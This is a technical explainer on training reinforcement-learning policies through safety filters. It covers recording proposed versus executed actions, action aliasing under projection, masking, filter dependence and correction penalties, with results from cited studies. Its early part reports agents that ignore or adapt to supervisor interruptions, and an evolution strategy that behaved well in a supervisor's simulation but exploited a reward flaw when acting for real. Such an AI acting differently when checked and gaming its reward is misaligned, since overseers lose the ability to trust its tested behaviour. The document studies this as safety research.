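No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both worlds. When the supervisor stops a Q-learning agent, the step is logged as the agent standing still and making no progress, which lowers the value of standing still. The value of walking on doesn't change, so the agent has no reason to press the button. An algorithm that ignores overrides in this way also ignores damage to itself, so it treats the whisky as harmless. After a drink, each random stumble lowers the value of the stumble itself, and the agent still estimates values as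 if it could walk straight to the goal.

In Off-Switch, virtual Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests. Some runs switched back and forth between strategies during training, probably because that experiment used a fixed learning rate. Even so, virtual Sarsa helps explain why Q-learning ignores modified actions while Sarsa adapts to them. Leike and colleagues had seen this difference and suspected that it came from Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still behaves like Q-learning, so the difference must come from which next action the update uses.

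In another experiment, a supervisor simulated the policy before letting it act for real. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation but exploit a flaw in the reward when acting for real.

Langlois and Everitt also point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the record held the proposed action. An entry would then show that the drunk agent proposed a step to the right and ended up on the left. Over many such entries, the value of every proposal made while drunk would fall, and so would the value of drinking. Q-learning would be treating the override as part of the environment, and so solving the filtered decision process described in the previous section.

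This works only if the override depends on just the state and the action the policy proposes there. A supervisor who also examines the rest of the policy may respond differently to the same proposal after each update, and no fixed environment can represent that.

A designer can therefore get the right behaviour in both worlds by recording the executed action when the supervisor intervenes and the proposed action when the whisky changes what the agent does. On a real robot, the software would have to distinguish the two kinds of change, for example whether a wheel stopped because of a supervisor's command or a jammed axle.

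The better action to record depends on whether the safety filter will stay in place after training. If it will be removed, the policy shouldn't adapt to it, which favours recording the executed action. If it will stay, adapting to it is usually the purpose of training with it, so the proposed action is the natural one to record.

### Actions that never take effect

The argument for training on executed actions is incomplete if the filter always blocks unsafe actions. Q-learning's convergence result requires every action to be executed infinitely often in every state, and such a filter never lets the unsafe ones execute.

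Orseau and Armstrong dealt with this by letting some interruptions fail. On one of their schedules, an attempted interruption on the nth visit to a state takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n, which is 90% on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. Interruptions become nearly certain to work, but the robot can still try every action an unlimited number of times. This is reasonable for a warehouse robot caught in the rain. But if a filter keeps a car away from a wall, letting through even one unsafe action in a hundred could cause a crash.

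Suppose the vehicle uses Q-learning with whole-number speeds, considers only the immediate reward, and has a filter that always caps the speed at 5. If the record contains the executed actions, the table entries for 0 to 5 become accurate, while the entries for 6 to 10 keep their starting values. If those values were 0, the policy settles on 5, which is also safe without the filter. If they were 20, the policy keeps proposing speeds above the cap forever. Each time, the vehicle drives at 5 and the algorithm updates the entry for 5, so the incorrect entries for higher speeds are never corrected.

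A neural network estimates the value of a speed of 9 partly from what it has learned about lower speeds, because it has no separate entry for each speed. Since the reward rose steadily from 0 to 5, the network may well predict that a speed of 9 earns a reward of 9. The policy would then output speeds above the cap, even though the record contains no reward for a speed above 5.

If the filter occasionally let a high speed through, and a crash reduced the reward, Q-learning would learn that 6 is the best speed and that anything faster is disastrous. A learner that ignores the filter can still learn about danger if the record contains some examples of it, but a strict filter removes those examples.

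Masking can avoid this problem. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a version of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network. Krasowski and colleagues describe a masked DQN that chooses only among safe actions and limits the maximum in its update to the safe actions in the next state, so its estimates never rely on an action that the filter would block. If the mask is perfect, the algorithm solves the equation for the best safe policy given in the previous section. But, as with any masking, it has to know every safe action in each state.

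### Policy gradients

Many current systems use *policy-gradient* methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly. They make a recorded action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The convergence results for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover policy-gradient methods.

Langlois and Everitt ran one small test of REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. The agent chose among three options that paid 1, 0 and −1, but the environment inverted its preferences, so the options it favoured were the least likely to take effect. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the option that paid 1, and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to favour the option that paid −1 and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the options that paid 1 and 0 and earned −0.54, less than any of the others. Langlois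 and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one is a likely source of trouble, because a policy-gradient update assumes that the policy itself produced the recorded action. That assumption is then false after every override.

### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Researchers who train policies through filters have not agreed on what to record. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists thirteen general-purpose methods that use replacement or projection and one of four standard kinds of record. Five store the proposed action, six store the proposed action and subtract a correction penalty from the reward, and two store the executed action. None uses the fourth kind, which makes two entries after each override, one with the proposed action and a penalty and one with the executed action. All four kinds store the next state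 and basic reward that followed from the executed action.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four kinds of record on their pendulum and quadrotor tasks, with five algorithms and ten random seeds for each combination. The algorithms were DQN, SAC, TD3 (an off-policy method for continuous actions) and two versions of PPO, one for continuous and one for discrete actions. The differences were clearer on the quadrotor task, in which a simulated drone moves in a vertical plane and has to hold its position.

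They tested all four records only with replacement and projection. When masking is used with discrete actions, the policy can propose only safe actions, so the proposed and executed actions are the same. Their continuous version of masking rescales every action whenever the safe range is narrower than the full range, and recording the rescaled action makes the training data inconsistent.

The replacement filter in this comparison substituted a random safe action. Krasowski and colleagues also tried an emergency controller, but they did not record the executed actions in that case, because the controller can produce an action that a policy with a discrete set of choices cannot propose.

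Averaged over the five algorithms, recording the executed action improved the training curves for projection and worsened them for replacement. Krasowski and colleagues' explanation is that replacement changes the action more. Suppose the speed cap is 5 and the vehicle's policy, which usually proposes speeds close to 5, proposes 5.3. Projection lowers this to 5, a speed the policy might easily have proposed itself. A random replacement could be 1.2, which the policy would almost never propose, and on-policy algorithms aren't designed to learn from such actions.

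Their results for the trained quadrotor policies, with the filter still running, suggest that the learning algorithm matters at least as much as the type of filter. The table shows the average reward, where values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Projection: proposed action | Projection: executed action | Replacement: proposed action | Replacement: executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
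| PPO, continuous | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 | −0.44 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| TD3 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| DQN | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| SAC | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Recording executed actions made both versions of PPO worse with either filter. With projection, the three off-policy algorithms did slightly better with executed actions, but the gains were about the same size as the variation between test episodes. With replacement, recording executed actions made almost no difference to these three, so almost all the harm in the final results comes from PPO. With projection, the average of the five rewards was slightly worse with executed actions (−0.27 against −0.24), so the benefit seen during training doesn't show up in the final policies as a group.

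When trained with replacement, discrete PPO needed an override on 2% of steps if it learned from proposed actions and 82% if it learned from executed actions. For continuous PPO, the rates were 23% and 86%. One plausible reason, as in the vehicle example, is that an unsafe proposal never appears in a record of executed actions, so no update directly makes it less likely. Recording both the proposed and the executed action after each override didn't solve the problem for discrete PPO with replacement, which earned −0.38 and still needed an override on 32% of steps.

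Adding a correction penalty to the proposed-action record gave the best average training results with both kinds of filter. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this record where possible, and recommend storing the executed action by itself only with off-policy algorithms. They caution that the penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks, or may fail altogether if the policy finds an unintended way to earn reward.

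## When different proposals have the same effect

An algorithm that learns from proposed actions will often find that quite different proposals had the same outcome. If the filter turns both a and a′ into the same executed action, the machine behaves identically after either one, and both earn the same reward. This is *action aliasing*. In symbols, two different proposals a and a′ alias in state s when

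φ(s, a) = φ(s, a′)

Even a perfect filter causes aliasing. Suppose it replaces an unsafe proposal a with a safe action b. If the policy had proposed b instead, the filter would have let it through, so a and b have the same effect.

The term comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, in which Markgraf and colleagues work out exactly which proposals alias under projection. They assume that the safe set is *convex*, meaning that every action on a straight line between two safe actions is also safe. A direction n is *normal* to the set at a safe action b on its boundary if n · (c − b) ≤ 0 for every safe action c. Every unsafe proposal b + tn, with t > 0, is then projected to b. These proposals lie on a single line pointing straight out from the boundary where it is flat, and fill a wedge where it has a corner.

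### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each action is a pair of numbers (x, y), and an action is safe if x ≤ 1. Projection leaves safe proposals alone and turns every proposal with x above 1 into (1, y). The filter's *Jacobian* is the matrix of its derivatives. Its first row gives the effect of a small change in the proposed x and y on the executed x, and its second row gives the effect on the executed y:

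J = [1 0; 0 1] when x < 1

J = [0 0; 0 1] when x > 1

Outside the safe region, changing the proposed x has no effect on the executed action. The Jacobian is *rank-deficient* because the proposal can vary in two directions, but the executed action changes with only one of them.

Now suppose the reward is −x² − y² for the executed action, so the best action is (0, 0), well inside the safe region. The policy currently proposes (3, 2), and the filter turns this into (1, 2), which earns −5. At (1, 2), the gradient of the reward is (−2, −4), so reducing either number would help. The algorithm multiplies this gradient by the transposed Jacobian to find how the policy should change its proposal, and gets (0, −4). Training therefore brings y down to 0 but leaves x at 3. The policy ends up proposing (3, 0), which the filter turns into (1, 0), and it keeps earning −1 even though proposing (0, 0) would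 earn 0.

The derivative is correctly zero, because a small reduction in the proposed x changes nothing. Only a reduction of more than 2 would help, and a gradient contains no information about changes that large.

A second limit can remove the remaining signal. If an action must also satisfy y ≤ 1, the filter turns (3, 2) into the corner (1, 1) and every entry of the Jacobian is zero, so the policy stops learning in that state. If the reward were instead x − y², the best safe action would be (1, 0), on the boundary. The policy would still get stuck at x = 3, but this wouldn't reduce its return as long as the filter stayed on.

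Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) call this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. They point out that it can be particularly severe early in training, when an untrained network's proposals may be far outside the safe set in many states, so most of the data is wasted.

### How projection affects Q-learning and policy gradients

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad had already analysed how projection interferes with learning. They found different problems in Q-learning and in policy-gradient methods.

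The loss described earlier, when training ignores the filter, arises in Q-learning because the nearest safe action to the best action isn't necessarily the best safe action. For example, let x be a car's speed and y its steering, and suppose the right steering depends on the speed:

Q(x, y) = −(x − 2)² − (y − x)²

The best action overall is (2, 2). With the limit x ≤ 1, projection gives (1, 2), which is worth −2, because the car slows down but keeps the steering meant for the higher speed. The best safe action is (1, 1), worth −1.

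Gros, Zanon and Bemporad recommend searching directly for the safe action with the highest Q, much as the masked DQN in the previous section does. But maximising a neural network's output over a continuous safe set is usually harder than finding the nearest safe point.

For policy gradients, they distinguish between deterministic policies, which output a single action, and stochastic ones, which output probabilities. With a deterministic policy, the correct gradient contains an extra matrix M:

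∇J = E[ ∇π(s) · M · ∇A ]

Here J is the expected return, the gradients of J and π are taken with respect to the network's weights, and A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. M comes from differentiating the conditions that the solution of the projection problem must satisfy. When the active limits are flat, M = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors along those limits. In the two-dimensional example, N is the single column (0, 1), so M is the Jacobian given earlier. Curved limits also shrink the signal along the boundary. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is 5 units from its centre, the surviving part of the gradient shrinks to a fifth of its size.

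Leaving M out gives a biased gradient. In the earlier example the bias would help, because the algorithm would keep reducing x until it reached 0. But a network's weights usually affect several outputs at once, so the bias can do harm. Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and proposes (2 + θ, θ), and the reward is 3x − y² for the executed action. Whenever θ is above −1, the filter sets x to 1, so the reward is 3 − θ² and the best choice is θ = 0. Without M, the algorithm computes the gradient as if increasing θ still raised the executed x, which gives 3 − 2θ. It settles at θ = 1.5, where the reward is 0.75 instead of 3.

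With a stochastic policy, projection piles up probability on the boundary. If the policy draws x from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, about 69% of the executed actions have x exactly equal to 1. The executed policy then has no ordinary probability density, and the usual formula breaks down. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad prove that the following version is unbiased:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, φ(s, a)) ]

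The algorithm uses the log-probability of the proposed action but the advantage of the executed one. This supports recording the proposed action in policy-gradient methods, and it is consistent with the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, where PPO performed poorly when trained on executed actions. However, the proof covers only basic policy gradients, without PPO's modifications.

Random proposals can also make up for some of the lost signal. With a mean of 1.5, about 31% of proposals are below 1, and the policy can learn from these that a lower x earns more. With a mean of 5, only about 3 proposals in 100,000 are below 1, so the policy gets almost no signal.

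### The filter as environment or as policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building a projection filter into an *actor-critic* algorithm, which trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a network that estimates values (the critic). The filter can be part of the environment, as in the filtered decision process. The critic then estimates the value of proposed actions and must learn the filter's effect on them from data. Or the filter can be the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and the algorithm uses the chain rule to compute the policy's gradient through the filter.

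They prove that the best achievable value of every state is the same in both designs. The proof covers only states with at least one safe action and assumes that the safe set is convex, so that each proposal has exactly one nearest safe action. It also requires that every safe action result from some proposal, which holds here because projection leaves safe proposals unchanged.

For any policy in the first design, the executed policy is an equally good policy in the second. Conversely, a policy in the first design can match any safe policy in the second by choosing, for each safe action, a proposal that the filter turns into that action. This holds even if the filter is imperfect. If it is too strict, the best achievable value falls by the same amount in both designs.

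This result concerns the best possible policies, not whether a learning algorithm will find them. For a deterministic policy, aliasing affects the two designs in different places:

- With the filter in the environment, the true value function is flat wherever proposals alias. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 2), (3, 2) and (10, 2) all have the same value. A perfect critic would therefore have no slope in the x direction.
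- With the filter in the policy, the critic can be perfectly informative about safe actions, but the chain rule multiplies its gradient by the Jacobian, which removes the x component.

With perfect critics, both designs would give the same gradient. A real critic's errors can help when the filter is in the environment. A neural-network critic fitted to data from both sides of the boundary may retain some slope where the true function is flat, and that slope may lead the policy back, though it could also point the wrong way. With the filter in the policy, the algorithm calculates the Jacobian from the filter itself, so the zero is exact however inaccurate the critic is.

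Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained critics on random actions and adjusted a single action with 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the action reached the optimum, which happened to be safe. With the filter in either position, the action didn't reach the optimum, and even projecting the final action onto the safe set didn't give the best safe action.

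Both designs have the same effect for some stochastic algorithms, including advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C's critic estimates the value of a state without taking an action as input, so the choice between the proposed and the executed action doesn't affect it. Both designs also use the log-probability of the proposed action. If they start with the same weights and use the same random numbers, every update is identical.

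### Which design suffered more

The main experiments used four simulated tasks. Two were balancing tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor in position. In the third, a point-like robot had to find a short route around three obstacles. In the last, the policy controlled a battery and a heat pump in a building and had to keep the temperature steady and the electricity bill low. Markgraf and colleagues trained each version seven times with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and with A2C.

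They also tested remedies for aliasing. With the filter in the environment, they subtracted a correction penalty from the reward:

w × (distance between the proposed and executed actions)²

In the two-dimensional example, this restores a slope in the x direction, because a proposal of x = 3 now incurs a larger penalty than one of x = 2. When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty doesn't solve the problem, because its gradient would pass through the same Jacobian. There are two alternatives. A *distance loss* adds the same quantity directly to the policy's training objective. It pulls unsafe proposals towards the boundary, but the pull vanishes at the boundary, and the loss doesn't account for later corrections. A *penalty critic* is a second value network that predicts the discounted total of future penalties from the proposed action. Its gradient bypasses the filter and can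 draw the policy into the interior of the safe set.

The table shows the average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it gives the best result from four values of w.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, with correction penalty | Policy, with distance loss | Policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
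| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on every task except the pendulum. Several of the filter-in-policy training runs never converged, which is consistent with the complete loss of a gradient direction. With remedies, the ranking largely reversed, and the filter-in-policy design had the best average on three tasks and was close behind on the quadrotor. In the paper's statistical tests, at least one of the two improved filter-in-policy versions matched or beat the penalised environment design on every task.

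That comparison somewhat favours the filter-in-policy design because it had two remedies and so eight chances to produce a good result, while the other design had four. Returns also varied widely between runs. The reversal is therefore less certain than the large gap without remedies. Differentiating through the filter made training about 3.5 to 12.5 times slower, with the largest increases on the quadrotor and energy tasks.

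The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on the balance and energy tasks, and worse on navigation. According to the paper, this is because the best actions for balancing are often well inside the safe set, while the shortest way around an obstacle runs along the set's boundary, where the distance loss already leads the policy.

Without remedies, the two designs gave the same returns with A2C, as the theory predicts. Aliasing can still hurt the performance of a stochastic policy. On the pendulum, A2C scored −177 without a remedy, −25 with the best correction penalty and −7 with the best distance loss. On navigation, however, it scored −19.5 without a remedy, better than any version of TD3, and every remedy lowered its score.

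### Avoiding the filter's gradient

Lin and colleagues' algorithm never differentiates the filter. It first finds a better safe action, then trains the network to move its proposal towards that action. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example both numbers also have to lie between −4 and 4. Starting from the executed action (1, 2), the algorithm finds (−4, −4), the safe point furthest in the direction of the reward gradient (−2, −4). It then moves a small part of the way there, say a tenth, to (0.5, 1.4). Training the network to reduce the squared distance between its proposal of (3, 2) and this target lowers x as well as y.

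This search for a better point is the *Frank–Wolfe method*, a standard optimisation technique from the 1950s. Lin and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when the number of states is finite and the action in each state can be adjusted separately. For neural networks they rely on experiments, in which the algorithm significantly outperformed the comparison methods on a range of control tasks.

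The lost direction is a particular problem when training in a *differentiable simulator*, which lets the algorithm calculate exactly how the reward depends on each action instead of estimating this from trials. If a filter sits between the policy and the simulator, the algorithm must multiply the simulator's gradient by the filter's Jacobian. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore want a filter to have a full-rank Jacobian and to intervene as little as possible. They adapted two existing filters, one based on projection and one on rescaling, by changing the mapping or the gradient that the algorithm uses. On three control tasks, the filtered policies performed as well as or better than policies trained without a filter.

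### Masking and fallback actions

When there is a short list of possible actions, masking avoids aliasing between proposals because the policy can't propose an unsafe one. The network underneath may still give unsafe actions some probability before the mask removes them, and the mask hides how much. In the earlier example, masking turned probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0, 0.6 and 0.4. A network that gave 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 would produce the same result. The two networks behave identically with the mask on, but if it were removed, the second would take the unsafe action 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the first.

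Krasowski and colleagues' continuous version of masking also has no aliasing, as long as the safe range is wider than a single point. If the full range runs from −4 to 4 and the safe range from −1 to 1, the mask divides every proposal by 4. Each proposal leads to a different executed action, and the derivative is 1/4 everywhere. But the mask also changes safe proposals, turning 0.8 into 0.2. A filter that left safe proposals unchanged would have to turn each unsafe proposal into an action that the policy could also have proposed directly.

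Replacing unsafe proposals with a fixed fallback causes more aliasing than projecting them. Under projection, (3, 2) and (3, 0) still lead to different actions, so the policy can improve y while x is stuck. A fallback turns every unsafe proposal in a given state into the same action, so the Jacobian is zero in both directions. Replacing unsafe proposals with a random safe action doesn't solve this, because they all have the same expected outcome. However, it does spread the executed actions across the whole safe set. Krasowski and colleagues note that this encourages exploration, whereas projection concentrates exploration on the boundary.

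Aliasing matters less when the fallback earns little, because the reward then changes sharply at the edge of the safe region, as with the filter that braked the vehicle to 0. In the two-dimensional example with projection, a proposal of (1.1, 0) earns −1 and one of (0.9, 0) earns −0.81, a difference that noise could easily hide. If the fallback were an emergency stop that earned −16, the first proposal would earn −16 and the second would still earn −0.81. A policy that varies its proposals enough to cross the boundary would quickly learn to stay inside, and a critic that smooths out the jump would slope upward toward the safe region. But a policy that made only unsafe proposals would still learn nothing from the rewards.

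A fallback action with a high reward has the opposite effect. If the filter always replaced unsafe proposals with (0, 0), they would all receive the highest possible reward, and training would not discourage the policy from making them.

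## Policies that work only with the filter on, and penalties for being corrected

Unsafe proposals that go unpenalized in training can cause accidents once someone switches the filter off. *Filter dependence* means that a policy performs well or safely with the filter on but badly with it off, because it trained with the filter on.

### Two causes, and a lookalike

Sometimes dependence forms because training never discouraged unsafe proposals, as when action aliasing let the speed-capped vehicle's policy propose 9 at no cost.

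A policy can also come to depend on the filter because it was never trained in the states the filter prevents. Suppose a filter keeps a car at least two metres from a wall throughout training, and the policy learns to propose only safe actions. Without the filter, a gust of wind or a small steering error could still bring the car within one metre of the wall. The policy was never trained that close to the wall, so its next action would be unreliable.

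*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) separates the two causes in an experiment where several simulated agents have to reach their goals without colliding. In scenes with three agents and four obstacles, policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) collided in 98.3% of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. The paper attributes this to aliasing. Policies trained with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that sticks to actions found in its stored data, collided in 8.0%. But with 16 agents, both kinds of policy collided in every episode. The stored data contained no crowded near-collisions, so neither algorithm had examples of them to learn from.

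The paper's remedy is to train the policy partly to imitate a reference controller whose actions have passed through the filter. This eliminated collisions in the original scenes and reduced them to between 2% and 13% with 16 agents. Imitation alone can't produce a better policy than the reference controller, so the researchers combined it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Giving the reward more weight raised the share of agents reaching their goals from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%, but also led to more collisions in the crowded scenes.

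A policy can also do badly without a filter because it was never safe. An untrained network would probably crash a car within seconds, and a good filter would prevent this. Switching the filter off would cause a large drop in performance, even though the network had learned nothing. A drop in performance is therefore not enough to show filter dependence.

### The 880-agent experiment

Hamilton and colleagues tested for dependence on the filter in three simulated tasks. In one, the policy has to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. In the other two, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to dock with it, moving in either two or three dimensions. Docking succeeds if the spacecraft comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, and arriving any faster counts as a crash. The speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second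 at 100 metres.

The four filters in the study combine two ways of judging an action with two ways of correcting it. The *explicit* filters use a safe set that engineers defined in advance, while the *implicit* ones simulate a backup controller taking over. Each kind has a fallback version, which hands control to the backup controller, and a projection version.

Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training:

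- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
- a filter and no penalty
- a filter, with a penalty for each override
- a filter, with the executed action recorded instead of the proposed one

The researchers used both PPO and SAC, with ten random seeds for each combination. Of the 880 agents, 800 learned the docking tasks. The other 80 learned the pendulum task, where the researchers tried only the implicit fallback filter and left out the penalty for breaking limits. They then tested every policy 100 times with the filter on and with it off.

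On the pendulum, only the PPO policies trained on executed actions came to depend on the filter. They scored 851 out of 1,000 with it and 307 without it, and their unfiltered runs lasted an average of 65 steps instead of the full 200. The other policies did about equally well with and without the filter. This is probably because the reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, far from the safety limit, so the reward encourages safe behavior even if the filter hides the consequences of a fall.

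Docking is different because a fast approach earns reward sooner. The table shows how often the PPO policies trained through a filter docked successfully.

| Task and filter | No penalty: filter on | No penalty: filter off | Override penalty: filter on | Override penalty: filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit fallback | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| 2D, implicit fallback | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
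| 2D, explicit projection | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| 2D, implicit projection | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |
| 3D, explicit fallback | 60% | 55% | 94% | 93% |
| 3D, implicit fallback | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |
| 3D, explicit projection | 68% | 54% | 89% | 89% |
| 3D, implicit projection | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

For policies trained without a penalty, success in the 2D task collapsed with three of the four filters when the researchers switched the filter off. Hamilton and colleagues describe this as learned dependence, but that doesn't explain all of the drop. PPO policies trained with no filter and no penalty docked in 73% of 2D runs with the implicit fallback filter and in 27% without it. They had never trained with a filter they could come to depend on, but they also hadn't learned to respect the speed limit, because they weren't penalized for breaking it. Policies trained through the same filter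 without a penalty did slightly better when tested without it, at 34%.

Success rates also don't measure how safely a policy behaves. In the 2D task with the explicit fallback filter and no penalty, the policies docked about equally often with and without the filter, but without it they broke a safety limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Their average return was around −20 in both tests, and speeding is the only item in the reward that could have lowered it that much, so this filter apparently let some speeding through.

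The penalty for overrides helped in most cases. In 3D, it raised the success rate with the filter off to about 90% for three of the four filters and reduced violations to between one and six steps per run. In 2D, it worked fully only with the explicit fallback filter. With the other three, the policies still broke a limit on about 150 steps per run when the filter was off, compared with about one step for policies trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding.

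One likely reason is that the penalty was small. Each override reduced the reward by 0.001, while policies trained without a filter lost at least 0.1 for every step over the speed limit. With the implicit fallback filter in 2D, the penalised policies still needed 108 overrides per run, which reduced their reward by about 0.11 in total, compared with the reward of 1 for a successful docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

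The researchers conclude that the explicit fallback filter is the best choice for training policies that don't depend on it. The results support this, but they don't show that fallback filters are always better than projection. In 2D, the implicit fallback filter led to the lowest unfiltered success of any filter with a penalty. Chance also plays a large part. Four groups of 2D policies trained in nominally the same way, without a filter and with a penalty for speeding, but their unfiltered success rates ranged from 68% to 93%. Some policies also became dependent on the filter while others with the same setup but different seeds didn't.

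The implicit projection filter failed completely in 3D. It overrode almost every step, even for policies that docked in about 80% of runs without it. Three training methods gave exactly the same average return with this filter on, which suggests that the policy's proposed actions had no effect on what the spacecraft did.

Hamilton and colleagues found more dependence on the filter with PPO than with SAC, but SAC is hard to judge here. The task's designers had tuned its rewards for PPO. No SAC setup docked in more than 6% of the 2D runs, so removing the filter could not lower its success rate by much. Penalised SAC policies could still be highly unsafe without the filter. With the implicit fallback filter in 2D, their average return fell from 0.4 to −47 when the filter was removed.

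Training without a filter while penalising violations produced policies that worked well without a filter more consistently than the other four methods did. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the override penalty when training itself has to be safe.

### Removing a mask, or never having one

Masking shows clearly why training through a filter doesn't discourage unsafe choices. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that start with equal scores, where the policy picks the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update raises the first action's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. If a mask removes the third action, the first score rises by 0.67, the second and fourth fall by 0.33 each, and the third doesn't change. The update never lowers a masked action's score, so an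 unsafe action can keep a high score throughout training.

They then tested the policy with the mask removed. The policy plays a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources and carries them back to a base. To give a command, the policy has to choose a square that contains one of its own units. Usually only two squares do, so a random choice is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 290 on the largest. An invalid choice wastes a turn but isn't dangerous.

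| Map size | Return with the mask | Return after removing the mask | Choices of an empty square after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

These figures are averages over four training runs, and each game lasts at most 200 steps. With the mask removed, the policy wasted most of its turns on empty squares on the two largest maps but still earned over 40% of its original return. Reinforcing the right choices had made them more likely than chance, but not likely enough for the policy to do without the mask.

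Leaving the mask out from the start causes a different problem. A policy can learn to avoid an action so thoroughly that it doesn't use the action when it becomes useful, as *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows. For example, "descend" does nothing in a corridor but is essential at a staircase. Each time the policy tries it in the corridor, training makes it a little less likely. The network uses many of the same weights in both places, so "descend" also becomes less likely at staircases the policy hasn't reached yet.

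For a simplified network, they prove that the probability of such an action in a state the policy hasn't visited is at most

e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total amount by which training has lowered the action's score in that state. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or about 0.023. If 500 updates each lower the score by 0.01, K is 5 and the probability is at most 0.00016. In their experiments with the survival game Craftax, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million. A bonus for randomness limits the fall but doesn't prevent it.

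The policies did recover eventually. With the largest network, the final return was 43.9 after training without a mask and 45.6 after training with one. But the masked policies' return fell to −0.9 without the true mask, about what a player would get for losing nine health points and achieving nothing. This score may exaggerate their dependence on the mask. It comes from a test with predicted masks, and these policies had never trained to predict which actions were valid, so a bad substitute mask could do more harm than no mask.

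Zabounidis and colleagues address this problem by training the network with the true mask while also teaching it to predict which actions are valid. In deployment, the predictions replace the true mask, so the policy still depends on a mask but generates its own. It scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 48.8 with true ones.

### Penalties for being corrected

The usual remedy for dependence is a correction penalty. The simplest version subtracts a constant:

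r′ = r − c whenever φ(s, a) ≠ a

The penalty that Markgraf and colleagues used against aliasing grows with the square of the correction instead. In the speed-cap example, a proposal a above 5 earns 5 − α(a − 5)², where α is the penalty's weight. Proposing 5 is therefore the single best choice for any α above 0, and a policy that has learned this drives safely without the filter. The same argument works for any filter that lets its own substitutes through. The policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the substitute directly, so the penalty doesn't lower the best return available.

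The constant penalty also makes 5 the best choice, but it penalizes proposals of 9 and 5.1 equally, so a policy that proposes 9 gets no signal that 8 would be closer to acceptable. The growing penalty provides that signal but becomes very weak near the limit. With α = 1, a proposal of 5.1 loses only 0.01.

The size of the penalty still matters when the policy explores. Suppose, as before, that exploration noise randomly moves each proposal up to two units above or below the policy's target. Aiming low now wastes speed and aiming high incurs penalties, so the best target depends on α. At α = 1 it is about 4.6, which is safe once the noise is off. At α = 0.1 it is about 6.1, which is above the true limit of 6, so a policy trained with that penalty would crash without the filter even with no noise.

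A policy trained with a correction penalty also learns the filter's limit, which may differ from the real one. Here the policy learns to drive at 5, although 6 would be safe, and it keeps doing so after the filter is removed. It loses one unit of reward per step but has a safety margin. If the filter were perfect and capped the speed at 6, the policy would learn to drive at exactly 6, with no margin.

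The docking results of Hamilton and colleagues show how cautious a real filter can be. In 2D, PPO policies trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding broke a safety limit on about one step per run. When the researchers tested those policies with the explicit projection filter, it overrode them on 135 steps per run. A correction penalty based on this filter would mostly penalize harmless actions the policy proposed.

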